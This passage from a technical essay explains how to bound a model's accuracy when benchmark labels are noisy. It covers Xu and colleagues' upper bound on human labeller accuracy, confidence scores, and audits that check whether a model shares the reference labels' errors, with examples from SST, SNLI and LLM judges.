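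Extra panel members help most when they have information that the model and the other members lack. For moles, such a member could be a dermatologist who examines the patient in person. Xu and colleagues also recommend having more labellers than classes where possible. With three labellers and five classes, all three can give different labels, which leaves no majority.

### One label per item or several

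Each extra vote on an item uses a label that the evaluator could have collected for a new item. Dorner and Hardt study this tradeoff for picking the better of two classifiers on a two-class task with a fixed total number of labels. They assume that each label is drawn independently and is more likely right than wrong. They prove that, if the total is large enough, the chance of picking the better classifier is highest with one label per item. They conjecture that this also holds for small totals, and found no exception in a numerical search over more than four billion settings.

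A rough calculation shows why it is better to collect single labels on more items than to take votes on fewer. If errors are independent, the difference between two models' agreement rates equals the difference in their accuracy multiplied by 2r − 1, where r is the accuracy of the labels. This factor is 0.6 for single labels that are 80% accurate and 0.79 for a vote of three, so voting makes the difference about a third larger. But the same budget covers three times as many items with single labels, which shrinks the sampling error by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, and this outweighs the gain from voting.

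An evaluator who wants to rank two models should label more items, but one who wants a high lower bound for a single model should label each item several times, provided that the panel's errors are close to independent. This is because a larger sample cannot close a gap that comes from label errors. For example, suppose that 3,000 labels come from independent people who are each 80% accurate, and that the model is right on 97% of items. With one label on each of 3,000 items, A is about 78.2%. With three on each of 1,000 items it is about 87.2%, and with nine on each of 333 items it is about 95.2%. The standard error grows only from about 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points.

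Dorner and Hardt's theorem also covers many cases in which the label errors are correlated with the classifiers' errors. It can fail if label errors systematically favour the worse classifier, if voting improves the labels in a way that favours the better one, or if unlabelled items are expensive. Dorner and Hardt call these cases unusual, but the first occurred in the mole example, where the imitating model outscored a more accurate one. They also define the correct label as the one a majority of all possible labellers would choose. Under this definition, most people can't be wrong about an item, which rules out the systematic human errors that a better model might correct.

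To show that a model is more accurate than people, an evaluator also needs several labels per item to estimate the people's accuracy. Xu and colleagues estimate it from how often two people give the same item the same label, which is impossible with one label per item. When the errors are independent, single labels also give a bound no higher than the people's accuracy, which is too low to show that the model beats them.

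## Certifying that a model beats the average labeller

To show that a model beats people, a lower bound on its accuracy must be higher than an upper bound on theirs. Most claims of superhuman performance rest only on the model agreeing with the benchmark's labels more often than people do. These agreement rates are at best lower bounds on accuracy, and comparing two lower bounds doesn't settle which accuracy is higher. Suppose a new dermatologist is right on 95% of moles, the labels are right on 90%, and her errors are unrelated to theirs. She agrees with the labels on 86% of moles. The imitating model from the earlier example agrees with them on 98%, although it is right on only 92%.

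"Human performance" can also refer to different quantities. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which models had overtaken the human scores. The human score was an average of individual annotators' scores for one task and came from a majority vote for most of the others. Xu and colleagues compare the model with the average labeller, whose accuracy they can bound from above without knowing any true labels.

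### An upper bound on people's accuracy

Two labellers who are both right about an item must agree on it, so people who often disagree can't all be right very often. Xu and colleagues' Theorem 1 turns this into a number. For a panel of K people, where Rᵢ is the label that member i gives:

Accuracy of the average labeller ≤ U, where U² = (1/K²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Rᵢ = Rⱼ)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of members, including the K pairs that match a member with herself and therefore always agree. U² is the probability that two panel members, drawn at random with replacement, give the same label to a random item.

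The proof of the theorem starts with a single mole that four of the five dermatologists on a panel label correctly. The chance that both draws pick a dermatologist who is right is (4/5)², or 64%. Two correct labels agree, so the chance of agreement on this mole is at least 64%. In general, if a share q of the panel is right about an item, the chance of agreement on that item is at least q².

U² is at least the average of q² over all items. That average is at least the square of the average q, because the mean of squares is never less than the square of the mean. The average q is the average labeller's accuracy, so taking square roots gives the theorem.

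Xu and colleagues prove it differently, one pair of labellers at a time, and their proof needs an assumption. They assume that labellers are positively correlated, meaning that each is at least as likely to be right on the items that another gets right as on items in general:

P(Rᵢ = Y | Rⱼ = Y) ≥ P(Rᵢ = Y)

Under this assumption, the probability that two members agree is at least the product of their accuracies, and adding up all the pairs gives the same bound. Xu and colleagues argue that the assumption is plausible because people tend to find the same items easy and often share a background. The proof by drawing names doesn't use this assumption, so the theorem holds for any panel. For example, suppose two dermatologists are each wrong on 20% of moles but never on the same ones. Their errors are negatively correlated and they agree on only 60% of moles, yet U is 89.4%, which is above their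 accuracy of 80%.

Errors that the labellers share with each other affect U differently from the lower bound on the model, because they can't make U too low. If every member of the panel misreads the same 10% of moles, they always agree and U is 100%. This is still a valid upper bound on their average accuracy, but it is too high to show that a model beats them.

### The version without self-pairs

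Self-pairs make the bound looser, especially for a small panel. If a is the average agreement between two different members, then

U² = 1/K + (1 − 1/K) × a

With three labellers, the self-pairs add 1/3 to U², whatever labels they give. Xu and colleagues therefore also define an "empirically approximated" upper bound, √a, which leaves out the self-pairs. They prove that the two bounds converge as the panel grows, and they use √a for their published confidence scores because it was generally tighter in their experiments.

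√a can be lower than the average labeller accuracy it is supposed to bound from above. Suppose one labeller is always right on a two-class task and another guesses by tossing a coin. Their average accuracy is 75%, but they agree on only half of the items, so √a is 70.7%. U also counts each labeller's agreement with itself, which raises the average agreement to 75%, so U is 86.6%.

The shortfall depends on how much the labellers differ. If their errors are independent or positively correlated, a is at least p² − v/(K − 1), where p is their average accuracy and v is the variance of their accuracies. In the example, p² is 0.5625 and v is 0.0625, which gives exactly 0.5. When all labellers are equally accurate, v is zero and √a is a valid upper bound on p. The correlation assumption does matter here. For the two dermatologists who never make the same mistake, √a is 77.5%, which is below their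 accuracy even though they are equally good.

√a is also safe when each item goes to a few people drawn at random from a very large pool. If a share q of the pool would be right about an item, two random members are both right with probability q², so the proof by drawing names works without self-pairs. √a then bounds the average accuracy of the whole pool, not of the people who happened to be drawn. Xu and colleagues note in the 2023 version that the annotators of their language benchmarks come from a large and diverse pool. This supports using √a only if the benchmark's developers also assigned people to items at random.

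### From a test set to a confidence score

The test set is finite, so the observed values of A and U may differ from their values over all such items. Xu and colleagues allow for this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If N independent measurements each lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2Nt²). The same bound applies to the probability that the average falls short by t or more.

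Their procedure has four steps.

1. Calculate U² on the test set from the individual people's labels.
2. Calculate A on the same items, using the panel vote as the reference.
3. Check that A is higher than U. If it isn't, stop, because the procedure can't certify the model.
4. Subtract a margin t₁ from A, add a margin t₂ to U², and work out how confident one can be that both margins are large enough.

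The average labeller's accuracy is at most √(U² + t₂), except with probability exp(−2Nt₂²) (Theorem 5). If the model corrects at least as many of the panel vote's errors as it repeats, its accuracy is at least A − t₁, except with probability exp(−2Nt₁²) (Theorem 6). The chance that at least one of these statements is false is at most the sum of the two probabilities. Theorem 7 therefore says that the model beats the average labeller by at least A − t₁ − √(U² + t₂), with confidence

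1 − exp(−2Nt₁²) − exp(−2Nt₂²)

To certify only that the model is at least as good as the average labeller, the evaluator chooses margins that use up the whole gap between A and U. Larger margins give more confidence, but widening one narrows the other. Xu and colleagues offer two ways to divide the gap. The heuristic method sets t₂ to half of A − U and t₁ to the remainder. The optimised method starts from that division and adjusts it in 100 small steps, each in the direction that raises the confidence score.

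The heuristic division usually makes t₂ too small. Because t₂ is added to U² rather than to U, it raises the human bound by only about t₂/(2U), which is little more than half of t₂ when U is near 90%. The optimised method therefore makes t₂ larger.

Both statistics must come from the same items, or the evaluator may be comparing people on easy items with a model on hard ones. Published comparisons often use different sets of items. Declerck and colleagues found that on most SuperGLUE tasks, the human score came from 100 test items, while model scores came from the full test set. For one task, those 100 items were 3% of the test set.

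### A worked case

The earlier example has two classes, independent errors, a 97% accurate model and labellers who are each right on 80% of items. The table compares the human bound with the model's agreement rate in that example, for an unlimited number of items.

| Panel size | Human bound (U) | Model's agreement with the vote (A) | A − U, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 78.2% | −21.8 |
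| 3 | 88.7% | 87.2% | −1.5 |
| 5 | 86.3% | 91.6% | +5.3 |
| 9 | 84.6% | 95.2% | +10.6 |

With three labellers, no test set is large enough to certify this model, although it is 17 points more accurate than they are. A larger panel helps by lowering the upper bound on human accuracy and raising the lower bound on the model's. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern with their coloured shapes, where the stronger model exceeded both upper bounds on human accuracy only when the panel had more than four workers for colours and more than six for shapes.

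With five labellers and 1,000 items, the heuristic method sets t₂ to 2.65 points and leaves 3.78 points for t₁. The human margin fails with probability at most 0.245 and the model's with at most 0.058, so the confidence score is about 0.70. The optimised method sets t₂ to about 3.7 points and raises the score to about 0.80. With 5,000 items, even the heuristic method's score exceeds 0.99. These figures are for the case where the observed rates equal their expected values.

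Much of the uncertainty at 1,000 items comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the most variable data possible. A yes-or-no outcome varies most when its rate is 50%, and these data vary less because the model agrees with the vote on 91.6% of items. An exact binomial interval uses the actual count of 916 agreements in 1,000 items. Its lower limit is the lowest true agreement rate at which a count that high would not be surprising.

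The human statistic is not a simple count, because five people can agree partially. The evaluator can turn it into one by drawing two names with replacement for each item and counting the items on which the two labels match. The expected count in this case is 744. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error on each side gives these bounds:

| Method, 95% confidence overall | Model is right on at least | Average labeller is right on at most |
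|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 87.3% | 88.7% |
| Exact binomial intervals | 89.7% | 87.8% |

Hoeffding's bounds overlap at this confidence level, so they cannot certify that the model beats the average labeller. The exact bounds certify this from the same data, even at 99% confidence. An evaluator with a small test set should use exact bounds.

### What the confidence score means

A confidence score of 0.95 means that the method would go wrong at most 5% of the time if the evaluator repeated it on new test sets. This is different from a 95% chance that the model beats the average labeller. To calculate that chance, the evaluator would also need to know how likely the model was to be better before the test. Suppose a company tests 100 models, only one of which is better than the average labeller, and certifies those that pass at 95% confidence. Up to five of the other 99 could pass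 by chance, so most of the certified models could be worse than the average labeller.

A score is negative when the two error probabilities add up to more than one. A negative score means the data don't guarantee that the model beats the average labeller. It isn't evidence that people are better, because the lower bound on the model's accuracy and the upper bound on people's accuracy may both be far from the true values.

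Strictly, the guarantee holds only if the evaluator fixes the margins before seeing the data. Both of Xu and colleagues' methods calculate the margins from the observed gap, and the optimised method picks whichever division looks best. Hoeffding's inequality is loose enough that this probably does little harm, but it is safer to choose the confidence level and the division in advance, as in the table above, and then check whether the bounds separate.

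An evaluator who calculates A with ten references and reports the highest value has ten chances to be misled by a lucky sample. A union bound corrects for this by dividing the permitted error probability among the ten references. On 1,000 items, reducing that probability from 2.5% to 0.25% per reference raises Hoeffding's margin from 4.3 to 5.5 points. The same correction applies when an evaluator tests ten models and reports the best. It accounts for sampling error but not for shared errors.

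Reporting the lowest A, the safer choice described earlier, needs no such correction, because the lowest A is too high only when every reference's A is too high.

### The published results on sentiment and inference

Xu and colleagues applied the procedure to models published between 2015 and 2020, which newer systems have long since overtaken. They used three tests. SST-2 has 1,821 sentences from film reviews, which a model classifies as positive or negative. SST-5 has 2,210 sentences, which a model grades on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Both have three human labels per sentence. The third test is SNLI, the sentence-inference benchmark described earlier, which has 10,000 test items.

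The human bounds were calculated from the individual labels, and A is each model's published score. The table gives the best model on each test and the two others whose scores exceeded √a. The published confidences come from the optimised method. The last column gives the confidences from the same method with the proven bound, U, in place of √a. "None" means that A is below the human bound, so there is no gap to divide.

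| Test and model | A | √a | U | Published confidence | Confidence with U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, RoBERTa+Self-Explaining | 59.1% | 66.0% | 79.0% | None | None |
| SST-2, BERT-large | 94.9% | 93.9% | 96.0% | Below 0 | None |
| SST-2, StructBERT | 97.1% | 93.9% | 96.0% | 0.62 | Below 0 |
| SNLI, pretrained Transformer | 89.9% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 0.93 | None |
| SNLI, SemBERT | 91.9% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 0.9999 | 0.71 |

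Xu and colleagues conclude from the published column that several models had already achieved superhuman performance with high probability. But even with √a, only the two SNLI models have a confidence above 0.9. With the proven bound, only SemBERT has any confidence, and its value of 0.71 allows a 29% probability of error. The 0.71 is approximate because the inputs are rounded to a tenth of a point.

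### StructBERT on film reviews

StructBERT still scores 1.1 points above the proven human bound, but with only 1,821 sentences, no division of that gap gives a positive confidence score. Exact binomial intervals come closer but still don't certify that the model is better, because at 95% confidence its accuracy could be as low as 96.2% and the average labeller's as high as 96.6%.

The case for StructBERT is stronger if the three labels for each sentence came from random members of a large pool. Then √a is a valid upper bound on the average member's accuracy, and the exact method puts that accuracy at 94.7% or less, below the model's 96.2%. So whether StructBERT can be certified depends on how the benchmark's developers assigned workers to sentences, as well as on the condition on shared errors.

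The certificate would also be for a combination of models. *StructBERT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2019) reports 97.1% for an ensemble that combines the predictions of several models built on another company's RoBERTa. Their single large model scored 95.2%, below the proven human bound.

The table in which Wang and colleagues report the 97.1% also lists a human score of 97.8% on SST-2. Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured that score for *Human vs. Muppet* by giving crowdworkers 20 practice examples, having five of them label each of 500 random test sentences, and comparing the majority label with the benchmark's. A model can score below the majority vote of a panel and still beat the average panel member. With only 500 sentences, the 0.7-point difference could also be due to chance.

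Theorem 1 can also bound the accuracy of votes if an evaluator treats each panel as one labeller. The benchmark's own panel and Nangia and Bowman's panel agreed on 97.8% of the sentences, so the average accuracy of the two combined labels is at most √((1 + 0.978)/2), or 99.4%. StructBERT's 97.1% is far too low to show that it beats a vote.

### SemBERT on sentence inference

SemBERT, introduced in *Semantics-aware BERT for Language Understanding* (2019), adds explicit information about meaning to the language model BERT. It can still be certified as better than the average labeller under the proven human bound if the evaluator uses exact intervals. On the published figures, these intervals put SemBERT's accuracy at 91.3% or more and the average labeller's at 90.8% or less, with 95% confidence. The proven bound is the right one for SNLI because the five labels on an item are not five random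 draws from a pool. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explain in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* that one label comes from the worker who wrote the second sentence to fit it. The other four come from workers who judged the finished pair, most of them from a trusted group of about 30.

The two statistics may not describe the same items. About 2% of SNLI pairs have no label that three of the five people chose, and evaluators leave these out when they score models. Wang and colleagues accordingly report 9,824 test pairs, while Xu and colleagues report 10,000. If Xu and colleagues included the other 176 pairs in the human bound, they lowered it, because those are the pairs on which people disagree most. Removing them would raise U from 90.4% to about 90.9% and, with the optimised method, cut SemBERT's confidence from 0.71 to about 0.25.

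The agreement figure may also be too low. Xu and colleagues' √a of 87.9% implies that two labellers agree on 77.3% of pairs. Bowman and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.70, which is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. With three classes that are about equally common, chance agreement is one third, so a kappa of 0.70 corresponds to people agreeing on about 80% of pairs. That would make U about 91.7%, only 0.2 points below SemBERT's score, and leave no confidence that SemBERT beats the average labeller.

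Bowman and colleagues calculated kappa on all of the roughly 57,000 pairs that several people had labelled, including the test set, so both figures could be correct. But a difference of almost three points is large for a sample of 10,000. The corpus is public, and recounting the test labels would show whether they are.

Hoeffding's inequality and the exact intervals also require the items to be independent. Bowman and colleagues had each worker write three sentences for the same photo caption, one for each class, so SNLI pairs come in related groups. If a model processes a caption incorrectly, it may get all three pairs wrong. The test set then carries less information than 10,000 independent pairs would, so the true confidence is lower than the calculated one.

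All of SemBERT's confidence scores also depend on the shared-errors condition. SemBERT was trained on 550,000 pairs from the same crowdsourcing project as the test labels, so it could easily have picked up the workers' habits.

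## Checking whether the model shares the reference's errors

Two matching labels may both be right or both be wrong, so an evaluator cannot count shared errors from M and R alone. The evaluator can look for the usual causes of shared errors, see how often similar models make the same mistakes on tasks with known answers, and get true labels for a small sample of their own items.

### Where shared errors come from

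The most direct cause of shared errors is training the model on labels from the same kind of people who supply the reference. On the RVL-CDIP pages whose labels the audit changed, LayoutLMv3 repeated far more of the original label errors than it corrected.

A model can also share people's errors without learning from their labels, because the same cues can mislead both. Suppose a model learns from biopsy results instead of dermatologists' opinions. Dark pigment is a reliable sign of cancer in most of its training photographs, so the model learns to rely on it, as dermatologists do. Both then miss the rare cancers that have no pigment.

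Hard items also make errors coincide, but they don't invalidate the bound by themselves. Suppose a dermatologist and a model are both right on the clearest 80% of moles and both guess at random on the blurred 20%. Each is 90% accurate. They make the same mistake on 5% of all moles, five times as often as two predictors with independent errors would. But the model is also right on another 5% that she gets wrong, so A is 90%, the same as the model's accuracy. The bound can fail only if the model does worse than a coin toss on the items the dermatologist gets wrong, which happens when those items are misleading as well as hard.

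Two models may also share errors because their developers trained them on the same text, built them from the same base model, or used one model's output to train the other.

### The colour and shape experiments

Xu and colleagues tested both their assumptions on the pictures of coloured shapes described earlier, with 100 pictures and ten workers for each task. The objects came in three colours and five shapes. The program that drew each picture recorded how many objects of each kind it contained, so the researchers knew the true answer. For each task they trained a strong detector on 512 generated pictures and a weak one on 128.

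Their first assumption, that labellers are positively correlated, held by a small margin. On average, a worker was right on 85.0% of the colour pictures that another worker got right, against 83.6% of all colour pictures. For shapes the figures were 58.6% and 54.2%.

The second assumption is the condition on shared errors. The table shows how the detectors did on the pictures the panel vote got wrong.

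| Task and detector | Gave the true label | Gave any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, weak | 100% | 0% |
| Colour, strong | 100% | 0% |
| Shape, weak | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| Shape, strong | 89.5% | 10.5% |

The last column counts every wrong label, including those that differ from the panel's, so this check is stricter than the condition requires. It also avoids the ambiguity in the theorem's wording, because a detector can't repeat more errors than it makes in total.

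The samples are very small, however. The panel vote was probably wrong on 19 pictures, or possibly on 38, because 57.9% and 89.5% equal 11/19 and 17/19, and with 100 pictures only multiples of 19 fit both figures. A detector with a 50% chance of being right on each of the vote's errors would get at least 11 out of 19 about a third of the time, so the weak detector's result is poor evidence that it would do better than half on new pictures. (With five shapes, it could do slightly worse than half and still meet the condition.) The strong detector's result is much more convincing, since a detector with a 50% chance would get 17 or more out of 19 only about once in 2,700 tries.

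The perfect scores on colours may come from even fewer pictures. Individual workers were right 84% of the time and their errors were only weakly related, so a vote of ten would rarely be wrong.

A larger problem is that the detectors had little chance to learn the workers' mistakes. A detector of this kind learns from the position and type of every object in a picture, whereas the workers gave a single answer for each of the 100 test pictures. Xu and colleagues don't state where the training labels came from, but the source was almost certainly the program that drew the pictures, which recorded the true labels. SemBERT and StructBERT, the models that come closest to a certificate in the published results, did learn from human labels, so this check provides little evidence about them.

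A closer test would train a model on an imperfect labeller's output and count how many of the labeller's errors the model corrects. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using language models in place of people. On 15 language tasks, they trained three larger models on labels from four small models that had already been trained for the task. The larger models averaged 82.5% accuracy, against 79.2% for the small ones.

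After learning from the small model, the larger model was right on 71.9% of the test items that the small model got wrong but that the larger model gets right when trained on true labels. This is well above half, but it excludes the items that the larger model gets wrong even when trained on true labels. The larger model probably does worse on those, so it probably corrects less than 71.9% of all the small model's errors.

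### Language models that make the same mistakes

The largest measurements of shared errors compare language models with each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average in the Hugging Face collection and 60% in Helm. Random choices among the wrong answers would match 13% and 33% of the time, respectively.

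These figures don't settle whether A is a lower bound, because they leave out the questions that one model gets wrong and the other gets right. But they do show how often the model has to be right on those questions. Suppose it gives the true label on a share x of the reference's errors, and that when both are wrong their labels match a share g of the time. The model then repeats g × (1 − x) of the reference's errors, so the condition c ≥ s becomes:

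x ≥ g / (1 + g)

If wrong answers on Helm matched only by chance, the model would need to correct 25% of the reference's errors. They matched 60% of the time on average, which raises the requirement to 37.5%. On the Hugging Face questions, using the observed match rate instead of chance raises the requirement from 11% to 30%. The requirement is never more than 50%, which is its value when there are two classes.

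The paper also reports that, on the Hugging Face questions, models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. An evaluator who picks the most accurate model available as a reference to tighten the bound is therefore also likely to get more shared errors.

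One experiment in the paper measures s − c, which determines whether the bound holds. The researchers used a company's most accurate model as a judge and scored other models by how often they gave the same answer as the judge. This score is A with the judge as the reference, so it exceeds a model's true accuracy by s − c. On Helm, the scores were too high for models less accurate than the judge, often most of all for models from the judge's own company, and too low for models more accurate than the judge.

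So the bound tended to fail for models worse than the reference and to hold for models better than it. An evaluator can't rely on this pattern, because they are trying to find out whether the model is better than the reference.

Goel and colleagues found the same link between accuracy and shared errors with a measure that corrects for chance. They calculate how often two models agree, and how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were unrelated. Their score is

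(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of zero means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and a score of one means they always agree. The researchers divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

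Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of the errors that models appear to share. When a key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake, and accurate models do this most often. Both papers treat the keys as correct, so they may overstate how many errors the best models share. Rechecking a few hundred questions on which the best models agree with each other but not with the key would show by how much.

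Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which is from another company. Yet the smaller model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 41% right compared with Llama's 51%. Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher marks than other models of the same accuracy. Using a different model as the judge therefore doesn't remove the bias if the two models make similar mistakes.

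### When a whole panel of models agrees

Taking a vote of many models to avoid one model's peculiarities helps less if the models tend to make the same errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested a panel of 32 models on three sets of language-inference questions that large numbers of people had answered. The panel was equivalent to about two judges with unrelated errors (between 1.97 and 2.23). By the usual formula for correlated votes, this implies an average correlation between two judges' errors of 0.43 to 0.49.

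They also compared the spread of the panel's answers with that of people's answers to the same question. By this measure, the 32 models were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people. The researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of models of the same kind would be equivalent to at most four people, so adding more would barely help.

Choosing more diverse members does help. For panels of five and seven, Li and colleagues started with the most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and the accuracy of the vote by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked fifteenth or lower. The strongest models gave many of the same answers, so a weaker model with different errors added more to the vote. However, the researchers measured accuracy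 against human labels, so an error that the models shared with people would have been scored as correct.

Models can also agree on wrong answers because of how the evaluator sets the task. For *NepPlural*, Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026) collected Nepali YouTube comments about emigration. They asked three language models to label each writer's stance, main motive, values and mood, and required a label for all four. Three native speakers labelled 300 of the comments and judged that 116 expressed no attitude to migration. One of these, for example, asked for a video about corruption in a public trust.

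The models had to assign labels to those 116 comments, and they tended to choose the same ones. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.72, compared with 0.55 for the native speakers, but their average F1 against the human labels was only 0.47 to 0.50. The same models scored 0.83 to 0.86 on comments where the native speakers did find an attitude, so the missing option caused most of the disagreement with the human labels.

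When Nyachhyon and colleagues allowed the models to answer that a comment expressed no attitude, F1 rose to between 0.67 and 0.75, while agreement between the models (kappa) fell slightly, to 0.65. An evaluator who chose between the two sets of instructions by kappa would have chosen the worse one. A simple precaution is to include a "none of these" option for both the model and the reference before calculating A.

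Even with that option, all three models labelled a question about how much one can save abroad as favouring migration, though the native speakers saw no stance in it. Better instructions removed most of the shared errors, but finding the rest still required human labels.

### An audit with a few trusted labels

An evaluator who can get true labels for a few items can measure the shared errors directly. Xu and colleagues recommend doing this wherever possible before relying on their bounds, but they do not say how many labels to collect or which items to choose.

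Suppose a model and a dermatologist each sort 1,000 skin lesions into five kinds and agree on 850 of them. The evaluator picks 100 of the agreements and 50 of the disagreements at random and gets a biopsy result for each. The table shows the findings scaled up to the whole test set.

| Biopsy finding | Count in the audit | Share of all 1,000 lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, both right | 98 of 100 | 83.3% |
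| Agreement, both wrong (s) | 2 of 100 | 1.7% |
| Disagreement, model right (c) | 30 of 50 | 9.0% |
| Disagreement, dermatologist right | 15 of 50 | 4.5% |
| Disagreement, both wrong | 5 of 50 | 1.5% |

The model's estimated accuracy is A + c − s, or 85% + 9.0% − 1.7% = 92.3%. The dermatologist's is 87.8%. The model corrects more than five times as many errors as it repeats, so 85% is a valid but loose lower bound.

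The disagreements alone also show how many shared errors the bound can tolerate. If the model is right in a share d of the disagreements, it corrects d × (1 − A) of all items. The bound holds until the shared errors reach the same number, which happens when their share of the agreements is:

Break-even rate = d × (1 − A) / A

In the example this is 0.6 × 0.15 / 0.85, or 10.6%. The evaluator therefore only has to show that fewer than 10.6% of the agreements are shared errors, which is much easier than measuring their exact rate.

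The break-even rate falls quickly as A rises. The next table keeps d at 60%.

| Agreement rate (A) | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
| 70% | 25.7% |
| 85% | 10.6% |
| 95% | 3.2% |
| 98% | 1.2% |

At 98% agreement, slightly more than one shared error per hundred agreements is enough to invalidate the bound. Ruling out that rate of shared errors takes hundreds of trusted labels, so the audit has to be larger when agreement is higher.

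In the example, 150 biopsy results are enough to check the condition with 95% confidence. Exact binomial intervals, each with a 2.5% chance of error, show that the model is right in at least 45.2% of the disagreements and that shared errors make up at most 7.0% of the agreements. If d is 45.2%, the break-even rate is 8.0%, which is still above 7.0%.

Sampling the two groups separately also gives a more precise estimate of accuracy than choosing 150 lesions at random from the whole test set, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points instead of 2.2. The gain comes from checking a larger share of the disagreements, where we are least sure whether the model is right.

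The trusted labels must come from a source that doesn't share the reference's errors. A second dermatologist who looks at the same photographs may miss the same pale cancers and report that the agreements are all correct. If evaluators must use people, they should give them extra information, such as the patient's history or a closer examination. They should also hide both existing labels and mix the agreements with the disagreements, so that the checkers don't know which items are in dispute.

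The gap between the observed rate and the break-even rate leaves some room for mistakes by the trusted source. In the example, the audit finds shared errors in 2% of the agreements. If the source had missed three of every four shared errors, the true rate would be 8%, still below the break-even rate of 10.6%.

### Why checking only the disagreements is not enough

If an evaluator uses trusted labels to correct the reference only where it disagrees with the model, the model's new score will be too high unless the two share no errors. Every disagreement contains at least one wrong label, which is a reason to check those items, but shared errors are among the agreements and still count as correct.

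The corrected score counts every agreement as correct, including the shared errors, along with every disagreement in which the model was right. It therefore equals A + c, which is the model's true accuracy plus s. In the lesion example, the corrected score is 94.0% and the true accuracy is 92.3%.

The error can be much larger for a model that has learned the labellers' mistakes. The imitating model from the mole example disagreed with the labels on 20 of 1,000 moles and was right about all 20. After an evaluator corrects those 20 labels, the model scores 100%. Its true accuracy is 92%, because it also repeats 80 of the labellers' mistakes, which the evaluator left uncorrected.

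In medicine this procedure is called discrepant analysis. A laboratory compares a new test for an infection with an older one and runs a third test only on the samples where the two disagree. The third test can show that the new test was right where the two disagreed, but the laboratory never runs it on the samples that both tests got wrong. Even a perfect third test therefore leaves the new test looking better than it is.

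The same problem arises when people check a classifier's labels for documents. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions* simulates it with 100 documents and two classes. Two simulated people, each right 80% of the time, label every document, and a third with the same accuracy chooses the label when they disagree. One classifier has an 84% chance of labelling each document correctly, and another has a 76% chance.

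The simulation measured recall, the share of relevant documents that a classifier finds. The worse classifier's true recall was 77%. Its measured recall was 63% against the human labels and 79% after the disagreements were settled using the true labels. For the better classifier, the figures were 81%, 63% and 81%, so the expected overstatement did not appear. Differences this small mean little, because there were only 31 relevant documents and a single run.

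We can calculate the long-run accuracy for the same set-up. The last row of the table covers the more realistic case in which a fourth person, also right 80% of the time, settles the disagreements. (The page reports such a score for the better classifier, but the code calculates it from the labels corrected with the truth.)

| | Better classifier | Worse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 84.0% | 76.0% |
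| Score against the human labels | 76.9% | 70.6% |
| Score after the truth settles disagreements | 85.7% | 78.5% |
| Score after a fourth person settles them | 86.8% | 81.2% |

The uncorrected scores are too low and the corrected ones too high, as the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research concludes. Mistakes by the fourth person inflate the corrected scores further, because the classifier is wrong in most of the disagreements, and each time the fourth person mistakenly agrees with it, a wrong answer is counted as correct.

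These overstatements are modest because the simulated model's errors are unrelated to the reference's. They grow with the number of errors the two share, so the procedure is least reliable for models trained on labels from the same people who labelled the reference.

The physicists' audit of Humanity's Last Exam, described earlier, had a similar gap because it left out every question where the grader had accepted one of the model's answers.

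Correcting only the disagreements also distorts comparisons between models. If developers correct a benchmark's labels only where their newest model disagrees with them, any errors the model shares with the labels remain. An older model that gets those items right still loses points for them.

The corrected score, A + c, is valid only as an upper bound on the model's true accuracy. If the trusted labels are right, this bound holds no matter how many errors the model shares with the reference. In the lesion example, checking only the disagreements shows that the accuracy is at most about 94%, apart from sampling error. To show that it is at least 85%, the evaluator also has to check some of the agreements.

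## Other ways to estimate accuracy when the condition is in doubt

If an evaluator can't show that the model corrects the reference's errors at least as often as it repeats them, they can use other information, such as the reference's error rate or a third set of labels. The estimate depends on which they use. Suppose a model and a dermatologist each sort 1,000 moles into cancerous and harmless. They agree on 850, so the agreement rate A is 85%, and the dermatologist is wrong on 100.

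### A range from the reference's error rate

With two classes, the model either corrects or repeats each of the dermatologist's errors, so c + s = 10%. The equation for the exact gap then becomes:

True accuracy = A + c − s = 85% + 10% − 2s

The shared errors, s, are between zero and 10%, so the model's accuracy is between 75% and 95%. The lower limit is the earlier bound of A minus the reference's error rate, and neither limit depends on how the errors overlap. The agreement rate of 85% is the middle of the range, and the model's accuracy is at least that high if c ≥ s.

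The dermatologist's error rate might come from an earlier study in which her patients had biopsies. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), a review of how researchers assess medical tests without a perfect reference, lists seven methods for a reference with known error rates. Only one gives a range, while the other six give a single figure, which requires a further assumption about the errors.

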